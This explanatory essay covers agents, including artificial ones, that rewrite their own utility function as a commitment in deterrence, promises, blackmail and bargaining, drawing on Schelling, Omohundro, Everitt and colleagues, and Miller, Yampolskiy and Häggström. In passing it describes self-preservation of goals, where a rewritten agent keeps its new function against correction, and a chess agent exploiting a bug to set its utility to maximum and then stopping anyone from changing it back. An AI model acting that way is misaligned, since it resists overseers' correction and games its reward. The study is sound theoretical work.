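# Rewriting one's own utility function as a commitment: threats, bargaining and later decisions

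## Why an agent might want to bind its later self

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent chooses the action it expects to score highest. The agent can be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. Economists mostly assume that an agent may choose differently as it learns, but that its utility function stays the same.

An agent that can edit itself might replace its utility function. It would then make later choices by the new function, including some it would have made differently under the original. A rewrite can therefore serve as a commitment, an act that fixes now how the agent will behave later, even if it would otherwise have come to prefer something else.

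An agent can benefit from restricting its later choices when other people act on their predictions of what it will do. If they can foresee that it would take a certain option, merely having that option can leave it worse off. An agent with stable preferences that deals with nobody else gains nothing from such a restriction, since it can decline any option it dislikes.

### Utility and expected utility

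A utility function scores outcomes by everything the agent cares about, including any concern for its neighbours' welfare or for getting even. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a simple reason to want preferences that fit such a function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. Preferences that fit a utility function can't form this cycle, because each city would have to score higher than itself.

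An agent rarely knows where its choice will lead, so it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the choice. For example, an agent might choose between a sure outcome worth 5 and a gamble with an even chance of 10 or 2. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, so the agent gambles.

### A threat that nobody believes

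The deterrence game below uses invented numbers. A rival moves first and either attacks the agent or refrains. If it attacks, the agent either concedes or retaliates. Both sides know all the scores.

| What happens | Agent's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Rival refrains | 10 | 0 |
| Rival attacks, agent concedes | 5 | 4 |
| Rival attacks, agent retaliates | 2 | −5 |

Reasoning backwards from the last move shows what the two will do. If the rival attacks, the agent gets 5 from conceding and 2 from retaliating, so it concedes. The rival can work this out before it moves. It will get 4 from attacking and 0 from refraining, so it attacks, and the agent ends up with 5.

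The agent would much rather have the 10. It might announce beforehand that it will retaliate against any attack, and a rival that believed this would compare −5 with 0 and refrain. But the announcement doesn't change the scores. Once the rival has attacked, the threat has failed to deter it, and the agent would lose 3 points by retaliating and gain nothing. The rival knows this too. A threat or promise is credible when others expect the agent to carry it out because, when the time comes, it will want to or will have no choice. This threat is therefore not credible.

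The rival would not need to be certain of retaliation to be deterred. If it puts the probability of retaliation at q, attacking has an expected utility of 4(1 − q) − 5q = 4 − 9q, which is negative when q is above 4/9. A 50% chance of retaliation would therefore be enough to deter it. But because the rival can see the scores, it puts q at zero.

Nash equilibrium does not rule out empty threats. It requires only that no player can do better by changing its own plan alone. If the rival plans to refrain and the agent plans to retaliate if attacked, their plans meet this requirement. The rival would lose by attacking, and the agent loses nothing by planning to retaliate because the attack never comes. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2019) explains that cases like this motivate a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium,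 in which the plans must also form an equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The plan to retaliate fails this standard because the agent would do better to concede once attacked. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the rival attacks and the agent concedes.

Real people do not always follow this logic. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. By backward induction, the second player should accept any offer above zero. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that people typically refuse unfair splits, which amounts to carrying out a costly threat in a game that will not be repeated. One interpretation is that these people care about more than money, so someone who minds unfair treatment enough loses no utility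 by turning down a few dollars.

Promises have the same problem as threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, imagine an artificial agent facing a woman, Alice, who can play Nice or Mean. The agent would willingly pay her to play Nice. But once she has done so, the agent has what it wanted and no longer gains anything by paying her. Alice foresees this and plays Mean. Both may end up worse off than with an enforceable deal, even though neither has reasoned badly.

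### Ways of committing

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costs the actor a good deal. There are several ways to do this, and most of them appear already in the work of the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*:

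- The agent can remove an option. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has no reason to wait for a retreat.
- It can sign a contract, or make a bet, that makes backing down expensive. In the deterrence game, a bond of 4 that the agent forfeits if it concedes would bring the score for conceding down from 5 to 1, below the 2 for retaliating.
- It can stake its reputation. If other rivals are watching, conceding today invites attacks tomorrow, and the prospect of those attacks may outweigh the 3 points that retaliation costs.
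- It can hand the decision to a delegate who has fixed orders, or who gets paid for carrying out the threat and bears none of the damage.
- It can change what it wants, so that when the moment comes it prefers to do what it threatened or promised.

A common example of the first device, which *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* also uses, comes from the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash.

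Schelling illustrates commitment by contract with a house buyer. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, since it is untrue. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price, plus the forfeit, would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling points out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. A contract of this sort often just shifts the bargaining to the seller and the third party, and it works to the extent that the third party is hard to reach.

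Contracts also need somebody to enforce them. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, objects that relying on the state for this leaves open what commits officials to punish people who break contracts and leave others alone. His own answer is a version of reputation, which he illustrates with two small games played in sequence. In the first, each player can gain 20 by turning on a friendly partner. In the second, the two can settle into a good relationship worth 50 to each or a bad one worth 20 to each, and either is stable once both expect it. If both expect aggression in the first game to lead to the bad relationship in the second, an aggressor would gain 20 and then lose 30, so each player stays friendly. The threat is credible because, once both expect the bad relationship, neither can do better by acting differently. If the second game were removed, or replaced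 with another round of the first, there would be no credible threat to deter aggression.

Reputation therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its word only if it expects a future that matters enough to it. Miller and colleagues add that an agent that can rewrite itself could break its word in public and then change its utility function so that people trust it again. Such an agent has less to lose from a ruined reputation than one that can't rewrite itself, so others will put less faith in its wish to keep a good one.

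Schelling's examples of delegation are modest. A car insurer, for instance, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. The Soviet Union took delegation much further during the Cold War with Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could not act. Hammond and colleagues use it to show that the power to commit has dangers as well as benefits. The automation that made retaliation believable also meant that there would have been little chance to stop the system once something had triggered it.

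Changing what an agent wants differs from the other four devices, which change only its circumstances. An agent that has burnt its bridges, posted a bond or sent off a delegate may still want to get out of the commitment, and may look for a way. Schelling mentions changing one's wants only in passing. He writes that a person making a threat might pretend to be so vengeful that the damage to himself would not hold him back, though he thinks this option "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". He does not ask what would happen if somebody could become truly revengeful at will.

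### How the idea developed

The central claim of Schelling's essay on bargaining, which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, which he had not read. He wrote the essay after five years on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw commitment used.

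Most game theorists of the 1950s used models that recorded only what each group of players could secure by cooperating. These models could not represent which players could bind themselves or others. Myerson credits Schelling with changing this. Reinhard Selten, whose later work did much to distinguish credible plans from empty ones, noted in 1964 that cooperative theory had assumed away problems of commitment, and he cited Schelling for raising them.

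Schelling later considered how people bind their future selves. His Tanner Lectures, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), describe someone who knows that he will want to watch the late film tonight, would now prefer not to, and so asks for a hotel room without a television. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He commits himself to guard against preferences he expects to have later. An agent that rewrites its utility function, by contrast, commits itself by deliberately changing its later preferences.

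That step came with work on artificial agents. In his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and a talk that March, Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would normally guard its utility function, because a machine with other goals would do a poor job of pursuing the present ones. He allowed three exceptions, two of which he considered far-fetched. The third, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is essentially the deterrence game. An agent in a conflict may add to its utility function a preference for retribution against whoever harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveal the new function to the other side. The paper adds, in a passage that Miller and colleagues reproduce, that the opponent has to believe the revelation, and that this brings further complications.

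Omohundro discussed the idea in one paragraph. Twelve years later, the economist Miller, the computer scientist Yampolskiy and the mathematician Häggström wrote a paper about it and extended it to promises, negotiation and blackmail. Häggström (2020) introduced the paper on his blog as a closer look at what happens to the theory of Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom when a machine has to deal with other agents. The paper argues against the strong orthogonality thesis, named in its title, which holds that in any environment more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. If an agent rewrites its goals because it is intelligent enough to predict how others will respond, then in some environments its goals depend on its intelligence.

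Miller and colleagues expect three conditions to hold in most cases where an agent would want to rewrite its utility function: the agent expects to do better by its original function if it makes the change, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. They treat the first condition as the deciding one and the other two as usually necessary for the first to hold. They expect that an agent that quickly became the most powerful in existence would leave its utility function unchanged, because it would have little reason to care how others treated it.

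## How a rewrite binds every later decision

An agent uses its current utility function to decide whether to rewrite that function. After the rewrite, it uses the new function to make every decision, including whether to change back.

### Choosing a modified function

Let U be the original function and U' a modified function that the agent could adopt in its place. At time t the agent still has U. For each function within its reach, U included, it works out

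V(U') = the expected value of U, given that its later self will maximise U' and that others will respond to U'

and it adopts whichever function has the highest V. If no other function does better than U, it makes no change.

U' will govern the agent's later choices, but this formula evaluates them using only U. An agent that wants paperclips therefore has reason to become one that would be content with thumbtacks only if it expects more paperclips as a result. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe the same reasoning for artificial agents whose preferences change during a game. An agent may choose a different utility function for the next period because it expects that acting on the new function will serve its current one better.

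An agent can change course on new information without rewriting its utility function. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When somebody settles the conjecture, the agent knows which to pursue, but its utility function stays the same because it covered both cases from the start.

V(U') − V(U) equals a gain minus a loss, both measured by U. The loss is how much worse the agent would do by acting on U' if others still treated it as before. It can't be negative, because acting on U is already the best the agent can do, by U, against any given treatment. The gain is how much better the agent does because others respond to U' by treating it differently. A rewrite is worth making when the gain exceeds the loss.

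In the deterrence game, for example, the rival attacks if there is no rewrite, and the agent concedes and gets 5. If the agent became a retaliator and the rival still attacked, the agent would get 2, a loss of 3. But a rival that expects retaliation doesn't attack, which raises the agent's payoff from 2 to 10, a gain of 8. The rewrite therefore produces a net gain of 5.

### Why the later self keeps the change

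An agent that has replaced its utility function U with U' makes every later decision by U', including whether to restore U. Suppose that U' is the same as U except for 4 extra points for retaliating, and that the rival attacks anyway. By U', retaliating is worth 2 + 4 = 6 and conceding is worth 5. Restoring U first would lead the agent to concede, so that option is also worth 5. The agent therefore retaliates, even if it remembers that it made the change for tactical reasons and knows that it would have conceded under U.

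The usual argument that agents preserve their goals, which Omohundro made for self-improving machines, also applies to the modified utility function. Miller and colleagues reason that an agent needs a criterion for comparing goals. An agent that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks can judge the two goals only by which leads to more paperclips, and the old one will probably win by that test. Once it has switched, it counts thumbtacks instead, so switching back usually looks like a mistake. It may still rewrite itself again if new circumstances make that worthwhile by its new function, U', but losses measured by the old function, U, give it no reason to.

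Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list goal preservation among the aims that agents with very different goals would share. They note an exception for games in which other agents' actions depend on the agent's goals. Their example is an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier for others to deal with it. By the usual argument for goal preservation, such an agent would then protect its new goal of honouring contracts just as it would have protected its old goals.

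Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They grant that an agent is normally more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, but they argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has. If they are right, an agent with U' could drop U' without any error of reasoning, and a rival couldn't count on rationality alone to keep the rewrite in place. But the strength of the commitment depends on how the agent values its future. An agent built to score its whole future by its current function would keep U', because it would count later failures, as measured by U', as losses when it considered dropping U'.

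### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare three such methods of valuation. At each time step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and, from all the available utility functions, the one it will have at the next step. It then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes of its environment. The utility of a single step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history.

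| Value function | Utility function that scores later events | Policy that the agent expects to act later | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Current or future (the result is the same) | Encourages it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Makes no difference |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | Discourages it |

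A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 14 that such an agent does best by adopting a function that gives 1 to everything. It then receives 1 at each step, for a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can be worth more. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that resets the agent's utility function. The agent uses the command to set its utility to 1 permanently, and from then on it only has to make sure nobody changes it back.

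An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function but does not consider that self-modification will change its later actions. It assigns a plan the same value whichever self-modification the plan includes, or if it includes none (Theorem 15). It may therefore modify itself by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits.

A realistic agent also scores the future by its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that a later self with other goals will act differently. Theorem 16 shows that if such an agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are as good by the initial utility function as those the initial policy would have chosen. The agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that do no harm by that function. A realistic chess player that found the bug would leave it alone, because a later self satisfied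 with any result would win fewer games.

The proof compares policies one step ahead. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that did worse, by the initial utility function, after some percept. Because the agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability, this policy would have a lower expected value than the initial one, and an optimal agent would not have adopted it. The result covers only the histories that the agent's own actions bring about, so a later policy may act badly in histories that the agent will never enter.

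The formula for V describes a realistic agent, which is the kind needed for a rewrite meant to deter a rival. A hedonistic agent can get a perfect score without deterring anybody, and then has no reason to prefer retaliating to conceding. An ignorant agent that noticed rivals responding to its utility function might rewrite it too readily, because it would expect to keep conceding after an attack and so overlook the 3 points it would lose by retaliating. Yet Theorem 16 seems to rule out a realistic agent becoming a retaliator, since retaliating scores lower than conceding under U.

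### What the theorems assume about the environment

The explanation is Everitt and colleagues' Assumption 8, that the agent's belief and all its possible utility functions are "modification independent". The belief is the agent's estimate of how likely each percept is, given the history so far. It is modification independent if two histories with the same world actions and the same percepts lead to the same predictions, even if the agent modified itself in one and not in the other. Everitt and colleagues call the condition on belief mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have enough integrity that percepts "cannot depend on self-modifications of the agent".

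A rival that inspects the agent's utility function before deciding whether to attack breaks this condition. The agent's world actions may be the same with U as with U', but the percept "attack" is likely with one and unlikely with the other. Assumption 8 therefore prevents the agent from believing that its environment reacts to the utility function itself, though such an environment may still exist. An agent with a modification-independent belief would then be mistaken about its environment, and would keep U even where a rewrite would have spared it an attack.

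Whether the rewrite benefits the agent depends on whether the rival reacts to it. Suppose first that the rival attacks with probability p whatever utility function the agent has. Measured by U, an agent that concedes expects 10(1 − p) + 5p = 10 − 5p, and an agent that retaliates expects 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p. Becoming a retaliator therefore lowers expected utility by 3p, which agrees with Theorem 16. Now suppose that the rewrite lowers the probability of attack from p to p'. The retaliator then expects 10 − 8p', which is more than the 10 − 5p it would expect without the rewrite whenever p' is below five-eighths of p.

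Assumption 8 allows others to react to the agent's actions, so a rival might back down after a display of force. But the agent could put on the same display without changing its utility function. In a lemma that relies on the assumption, Everitt and colleagues prove that a self-modifying policy has the same value as an ordinary policy that takes the same world actions in a model without self-modification. Under that assumption, a rewrite can't achieve anything that ordinary behaviour could not. The same is true of announcements, since an agent with any utility function can type "I will retaliate". A printout that faithfully showed the agent's actual function would be different, because its contents would depend on the rewrite, and the assumption rules out that kind of dependence.

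Without the assumption, the agent may well change its utility function, but it still has its original reason for doing so. A realistic agent picks whatever it expects at the time to be best by U. Any rewrite it makes is therefore, as far as it can tell, good by U on average, even though its later self may do things that score badly by U.

Four years earlier, Hibbard (2012) had reached a similar result with a similar restriction. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he asked whether an agent whose utility function kept it from deceiving itself about the world might change that function and then deceive itself. His Proposition 4 states that the agent will never change its policy, and therefore will never change its utility function. He assumes a constant discount factor, an agent that changes only for a strict improvement, and an environment that cannot read or write the agent's program.

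His proof works by contradiction. If changing to another policy were strictly better at some point, that policy would also be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could follow. But by definition the agent's own policy takes the best available option after every observation, including the option of changing policy then, so no other policy can be strictly better after any of them.

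A rival that inspects the agent's program is an environment that reads it, so the condition on read access excludes the deterrence case more explicitly than Assumption 8 does. Hibbard settles ties in favour of leaving the policy alone, so he shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues also strengthen the proposition by showing, in Theorem 16, that the agent makes only harmless modifications however it breaks ties. Neither result covers an agent that expects others to read its function and act on what they find.

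### Why the agent can't keep U and act as if it had U'

Miller and colleagues set three conditions for a rewrite, which describe the cases outside these theorems. In the notation used here, the deciding condition is that V(U') exceeds V(U). The other two, that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function, make such a gain possible. How others could observe the function reliably is a separate, difficult question.

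Miller and colleagues allow an exception for an agent that gets utility directly from changing its utility function. One of the far-fetched cases Omohundro mentioned is such an agent, which prefers its utility function to have a particular form. Assumption 8 excludes such agents too, because it requires both utility functions and beliefs to ignore modifications.

The condition that the agent does better according to U can look impossible to meet. Let π be the best behaviour according to U, and π' the best according to U'. If the rewrite is an improvement according to U, then π' does better than π according to U, which contradicts the definition of π. It also seems that the agent should just switch to π' and keep U.

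Miller and colleagues answer that the best behaviour according to U sometimes includes changing U. They imagine a villain with a gun and a neuroscanner who can see the victim's utility function. Unless it changes, he will shoot the victim and then destroy everything the victim values. No behaviour that leaves U unchanged will satisfy him, so the victim can't carry out π' while keeping U. The error in the riddle is to treat behaviour as separate from the function behind it, when the villain responds to the function.

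Another difficulty arises when a rival can't see the function and only predicts what the agent will do. If the agent keeps U and resolves to retaliate, but decides again once it has been attacked, the resolution doesn't make its threat credible.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses the same difficulty through the case of a traveller who gets a lift only if the driver foresees that she will pay on reaching town. In the paper, a causal decision theorist, who considers only what her present choice will cause, knows she won't pay once she has arrived, so she needs a commitment and may have to pay a penalty to get one. A functional decision theorist treats her decision process as if an accurate predictor could see it, and pays freely.

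An agent of the functional kind could therefore keep U and follow π', provided the rival relies on accurate predictions of its behaviour. It would still have to rewrite itself to satisfy the villain with the neuroscanner, who wants it to have a different utility function regardless of how it would behave with the old one.

### Solving the deterrence game with a rewrite

The agent in the deterrence game could rewrite its utility function in several ways, such as adding a bonus for retaliating or a penalty for conceding. The scores below are again invented, and the rival can see which function the agent has.

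| Agent's utility function | Rival refrains | Rival attacks, agent concedes | Rival attacks, agent retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original function U | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Bonus of 4 for retaliating | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Bonus of 9 for retaliating | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Penalty of 4 for conceding | 10 | 1 | 2 |

With a bonus b for retaliating, retaliation is worth 2 + b to the agent and conceding is worth 5, so the agent retaliates if b is above 3. A rival that knows this does not attack. The agent therefore never receives the bonus, but it gets 10 as measured by U, twice what it gets without the rewrite.

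The bonus can be too large. Once b is above 8, retaliating is worth more than 10, so the agent prefers being attacked to peace. In the game as it stands, it can't act on this preference because it moves only after an attack. In a wider setting, it might leave a border unguarded, insult the rival, or pretend that it has gone back to its old function and would concede. If this provoked an attack, an agent with b = 9 would retaliate and get 11 by its modified function. By U it would get 2, which is less than the 5 it would have had if it had never rewritten itself.

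A penalty on conceding deters the rival equally well. With a penalty c, conceding is worth 5 − c and retaliating is still worth 2, so the agent retaliates if c is above 3. Peace is still worth 10, so the agent has as much reason as before to avoid an attack, and raising the penalty from 4 to 1,000 does not make war more attractive. The two forms produce the same behaviour after an attack and differ only in how they affect the agent's other choices.

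A rewrite affects the agent's other choices too, whereas removing a single option leaves its preferences unchanged. Suppose the agent had kept U and destroyed its means of conceding. It would retaliate against an attack because it could do nothing else, but it would still score war at 2 and peace at 10. It would therefore guard the border, avoid insults and check carefully whether a reported attack had really happened. An agent that has added a bonus of 9 for retaliating decides all of these matters by its modified function. Because it scores a retaliatory war at 11, above peace, it has a motive to treat a minor border incident as an attack.

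The rewrite also affects choices that the agent didn't have in mind when it made the change. Suppose that after an attack the rival offers to return nearly everything it took, a settlement worth 9 by U. An agent that had destroyed its means of conceding, but could still accept a settlement, would settle, because fighting on is worth only 2. An agent that had instead rewritten its utility function to add a bonus for fighting would still settle if the bonus were 4, since fighting on would be worth 6, but would refuse if the bonus were 9, since fighting on would then be worth 11.

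A penalty for conceding also needs careful wording, because accepting the offer might count as conceding. If it does, a penalty of 4 would reduce the settlement's value from 9 to 5, and the agent would still accept because refusing is worth only 2. A penalty of 10 would reduce it to −1, and the agent would refuse. A larger penalty can therefore rule out a reasonable settlement once an attack is under way, even though it doesn't make the agent want an attack.

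A rewrite could in principle be as narrow as the removal of one option. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in a model without further self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility when the latest action agrees with the policy and none otherwise. An agent could adopt such a function for the policy "act as a U-maximizer would, except that you retaliate after an attack". But the policy has to specify what to do in every history, including those that nobody foresaw, or the agent will have no guidance there. A bonus or penalty is much easier to write down, but it also affects other decisions, because the agent has to work out for itself what follows from it.

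Some modifications add no bonus or penalty. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) distinguishes committing to take or avoid some action from committing by coarsening one's preferences, which means sorting outcomes into categories and treating all outcomes in a category as equally good. In the deterrence game, an agent could put the outcomes worth 2 and 5 into one category, "war", and rank peace above it. Under its modified function, retaliating would then be no worse than conceding, and the agent would not be tempted to attack. But it would have no reason to prefer retaliating either, so a rival could still hope that it would concede. A penalty above 3 for conceding would remove that hope by making retaliation the better option.

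### Why the rewrite has to come first

All these modifications deter the rival only if the agent adopts them before the rival decides. Suppose the agent keeps U for now and plans to become a retaliator if the rival attacks. Once the rival attacks, the agent uses U to compare its two options. If it rewrites itself, it will retaliate, and the result is worth 2. If it keeps U, it will concede, and the result is worth 5. It therefore keeps U. Rewriting would still lower the result by 3, but it could no longer prevent the attack.

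An agent that waits until it is attacked will therefore never rewrite itself, and a rival that can reason this far knows it. The ability to rewrite alone deters nobody, because a threat to rewrite after an attack fails for the same reason as the original threat to retaliate.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) makes a similar point about games in which several players commit themselves in order. A player who commits early can threaten to bring about a worse outcome unless the others comply, and a player who committed even earlier can threaten that player in turn. Committing last amounts to moving last. The last player to commit therefore cannot threaten anyone, because the others have already acted and cannot respond.

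To make a promise credible, the agent must also rewrite its function before the other player moves. In the game that Miller and colleagues describe, the agent would like to promise Alice a reward for playing Nice. Suppose it gains 10 if she plays Nice and loses 3 by giving the reward. If it rewrites its function beforehand so that it will want to give the reward, and Alice sees this, she plays Nice and the agent ends up with 7, as measured by its original function U. If it waits until she has played Nice, it keeps U, because withholding the reward leaves it with 10 instead of 7. Alice expects this, so she plays Mean if the agent hasn't changed its function before she moves.

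An agent that knew when its rival would decide could still wait until just before then to rewrite itself, so that U' wouldn't affect its other choices in the meantime. But it may not know. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the rival will decide, and the agent gets no warning. Each day without the rewrite, the agent then loses 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points on average, since an attack that it could have deterred would leave it with 5 points instead of 10. If having U' would lose it fewer points than this each day in its other choices, it should rewrite itself at once. If U' would lose it more, it shouldn't rewrite itself while the danger stays at that level. An agent that expects the danger to grow has a reason to wait, but only until the two losses are equal.

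## What a binding threat or promise gains in a bargain

If only the agent can rewrite itself, and the other side sees it do so, the agent can make threats and promises that it would otherwise have no reason to keep. Both have drawbacks for the agent, which arise in different circumstances.

### The price of a failed threat

In the deterrence game, a visible rewrite should prevent the attack, but the rival may attack anyway because it misjudges the agent, has motives the agent didn't know about, or makes a mistake. If the probability of this is q, the agent expects 10 − 8q by its original function U, since it gets 10 if there is no attack and 2 if it has to retaliate. Had it kept U, the rival would certainly have attacked, and the agent would have conceded and got 5. The rewrite therefore leaves the agent better off only when q is below 5/8. For example, the agent expects 6 at q = 1/2 but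 only 4 at q = 3/4.

The limit depends on how badly the agent hurts itself by retaliating. If the agent values peace at P, conceding at C and retaliating at R, it gains from the rewrite when q is below (P − C)/(P − R). If retaliation meant a war that ruined both sides, and scored −490 instead of 2, the limit would fall from 5/8 to 5/500, or 1%. A threat this destructive can deter an attack, but the agent gains from committing to it only if the threat is almost certain to work.

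A milder threat leaves more room for failure, but the rival has to believe it more firmly to be deterred. Suppose the agent can retaliate at half strength, losing 1.5 points instead of 3 and taking 4.5 from the rival instead of 9. An attack that met retaliation would then bring the rival 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, still less than the 0 it gets by refraining. The agent would get 3.5 if it had to retaliate, and the limit on q would rise to 5/6.5, about 77%. However, the rival would now refrain only if it thought retaliation more than 8/9 likely, compared with 4/9 at full strength.

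### What promises cost

When a promise succeeds, the agent has to give something up. In the game with Alice, if she plays Nice, the agent gains 10 and gives up 3 to reward her, for a net gain of 7. If she plays Mean anyway, the agent owes her nothing and is no worse off. So if Alice would otherwise have been sure to play Mean, the agent can accept any risk that the promise will fail.

The agent can still waste money on a promise. Suppose Alice would have played Nice 60% of the time with no reward, which is worth 6 to the agent on average. With the promise, the agent gets 7 whenever she plays Nice, so it gains only if the promise raises the chance that she does from 60% to more than 6/7, or about 86%.

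Miller and colleagues also consider having the agent threaten to punish Alice if she plays Mean, instead of making her a promise. If punishing her would lower the agent's utility by 3, as keeping the promise would, the agent loses 3 whenever a promise succeeds or a threat fails. When a threat and a promise would influence Alice equally, the agent therefore loses less on average with the threat if she plays Nice more than half the time. Alice would prefer the promise. Miller and colleagues propose that the agent rewrite its utility function to give itself a large disutility from breaking its word in situations like these, which can support both threats and promises.

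Most threats also contain a promise. As Miller and colleagues point out, a blackmailer's victim has to believe that the blackmailer will do harm if and only if the victim refuses to comply. A careless rewrite can fail the "only if" part. If an agent loses 5 points by harming somebody and gives itself a bonus of 6 for doing it, its modified function still favors harm by 1 point after the victim has paid, so the victim has no reason to pay. The bonus has to apply only when the victim has refused.

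### How the power to rewrite weakens a reputation

Reputation gives the agent another reason to reward Alice, which can make a rewrite less useful. Miller and colleagues note that the agent may still gain too much from breaking a single promise for reputation to prevent it. Reputation also constrains an agent less if it can win back lost trust with a rewrite.

Suppose future partners are worth 35 points to the agent as long as they trust it. If it can't rewrite itself, cheating Alice would save it 3 points and lose it 35, so it pays her, and she can rely on that. Now suppose that after cheating her it could restore everyone's trust with a rewrite that loses it 1 point in its other choices. Cheating would then leave it 2 points ahead. Alice can work this out, so she plays Mean.

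The result depends on the rewrite restoring nearly all of the lost trust. If it restored 90%, the agent would lose 3.5 points of future business, more than the 2 it gained, and would pay Alice after all. The break-even point is 33/35, or about 94%. If the future were worth only 7 points, the break-even point would fall to 5/7, or about 71%. The power to rewrite therefore damages reputation most when others would believe a rewrite almost completely. But an agent whose rewrites are believed that readily can rewrite itself before it deals with Alice, and get 7 − 1 = 6 from her instead of nothing. Agents do worst when they have a short future and their rewrites restore enough trust to make cheating tempting, but Alice would not trust them in advance.

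Declining to rewrite its utility function may also count against an agent. Miller and colleagues compare rewriting to a spell that people could cast on themselves, at some sacrifice, before a first date or a criminal trial, and that everyone knows would force them to tell the truth. People would then distrust anyone who didn't cast the spell more than they would if nobody could cast it.

An agent can still do worse by binding itself to complete honesty. In another of Miller and colleagues' games, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the agent learns which. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An agent known to be incapable of lying will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is. Silence therefore reveals weakness,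 and the agent loses the castle half the time. An agent known to lie can't convince the attacker that its castle is strong, so it is always raided but never loses the castle. If the agent loses 2 points in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the liar loses 2. Honesty would be better only if the loss from destruction were less than twice the loss from a raid. A rewrite that penalises broken promises but leaves the agent free to bluff about its castle avoids this problem.

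### Bargaining with threats

A deterred rival leaves the agent alone. In a bargain, both sides want a deal but disagree about its terms, and either may use a threat to improve its share.

In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, each side has a fixed fallback, the payoff it gets if the talks fail. The two sides choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over these fallbacks. If they are dividing money and each values every dollar equally, each receives its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total.

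Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extends the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Each side picks a threat to carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats together set the fallback, and the sides divide the gain over it as before. Nash (1950), in the RAND version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derives a solution in two ways. One starts from axioms that any solution should satisfy, and the other models the negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone.

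Suppose two parties have $100 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. With no threats, each gets $50. Now let the agent commit itself to an act that will cost it $5 and the other side $25 if the talks fail. The fallbacks become −5 and −25, so an agreement is worth 100 + 30 = 130 more than a breakdown. Each side gets half of that, 65, on top of its fallback:

- the agent gets −5 + 65 = 60
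- the other side gets −25 + 65 = 40

The threat moves $10 from one side to the other without being carried out. In general, if carrying out a threat would cost the agent c and the other side h, the threat raises the agent's share by (h − c)/2. A threat that would hurt both sides equally gains the agent nothing, and one that would hurt the agent more reduces its share.

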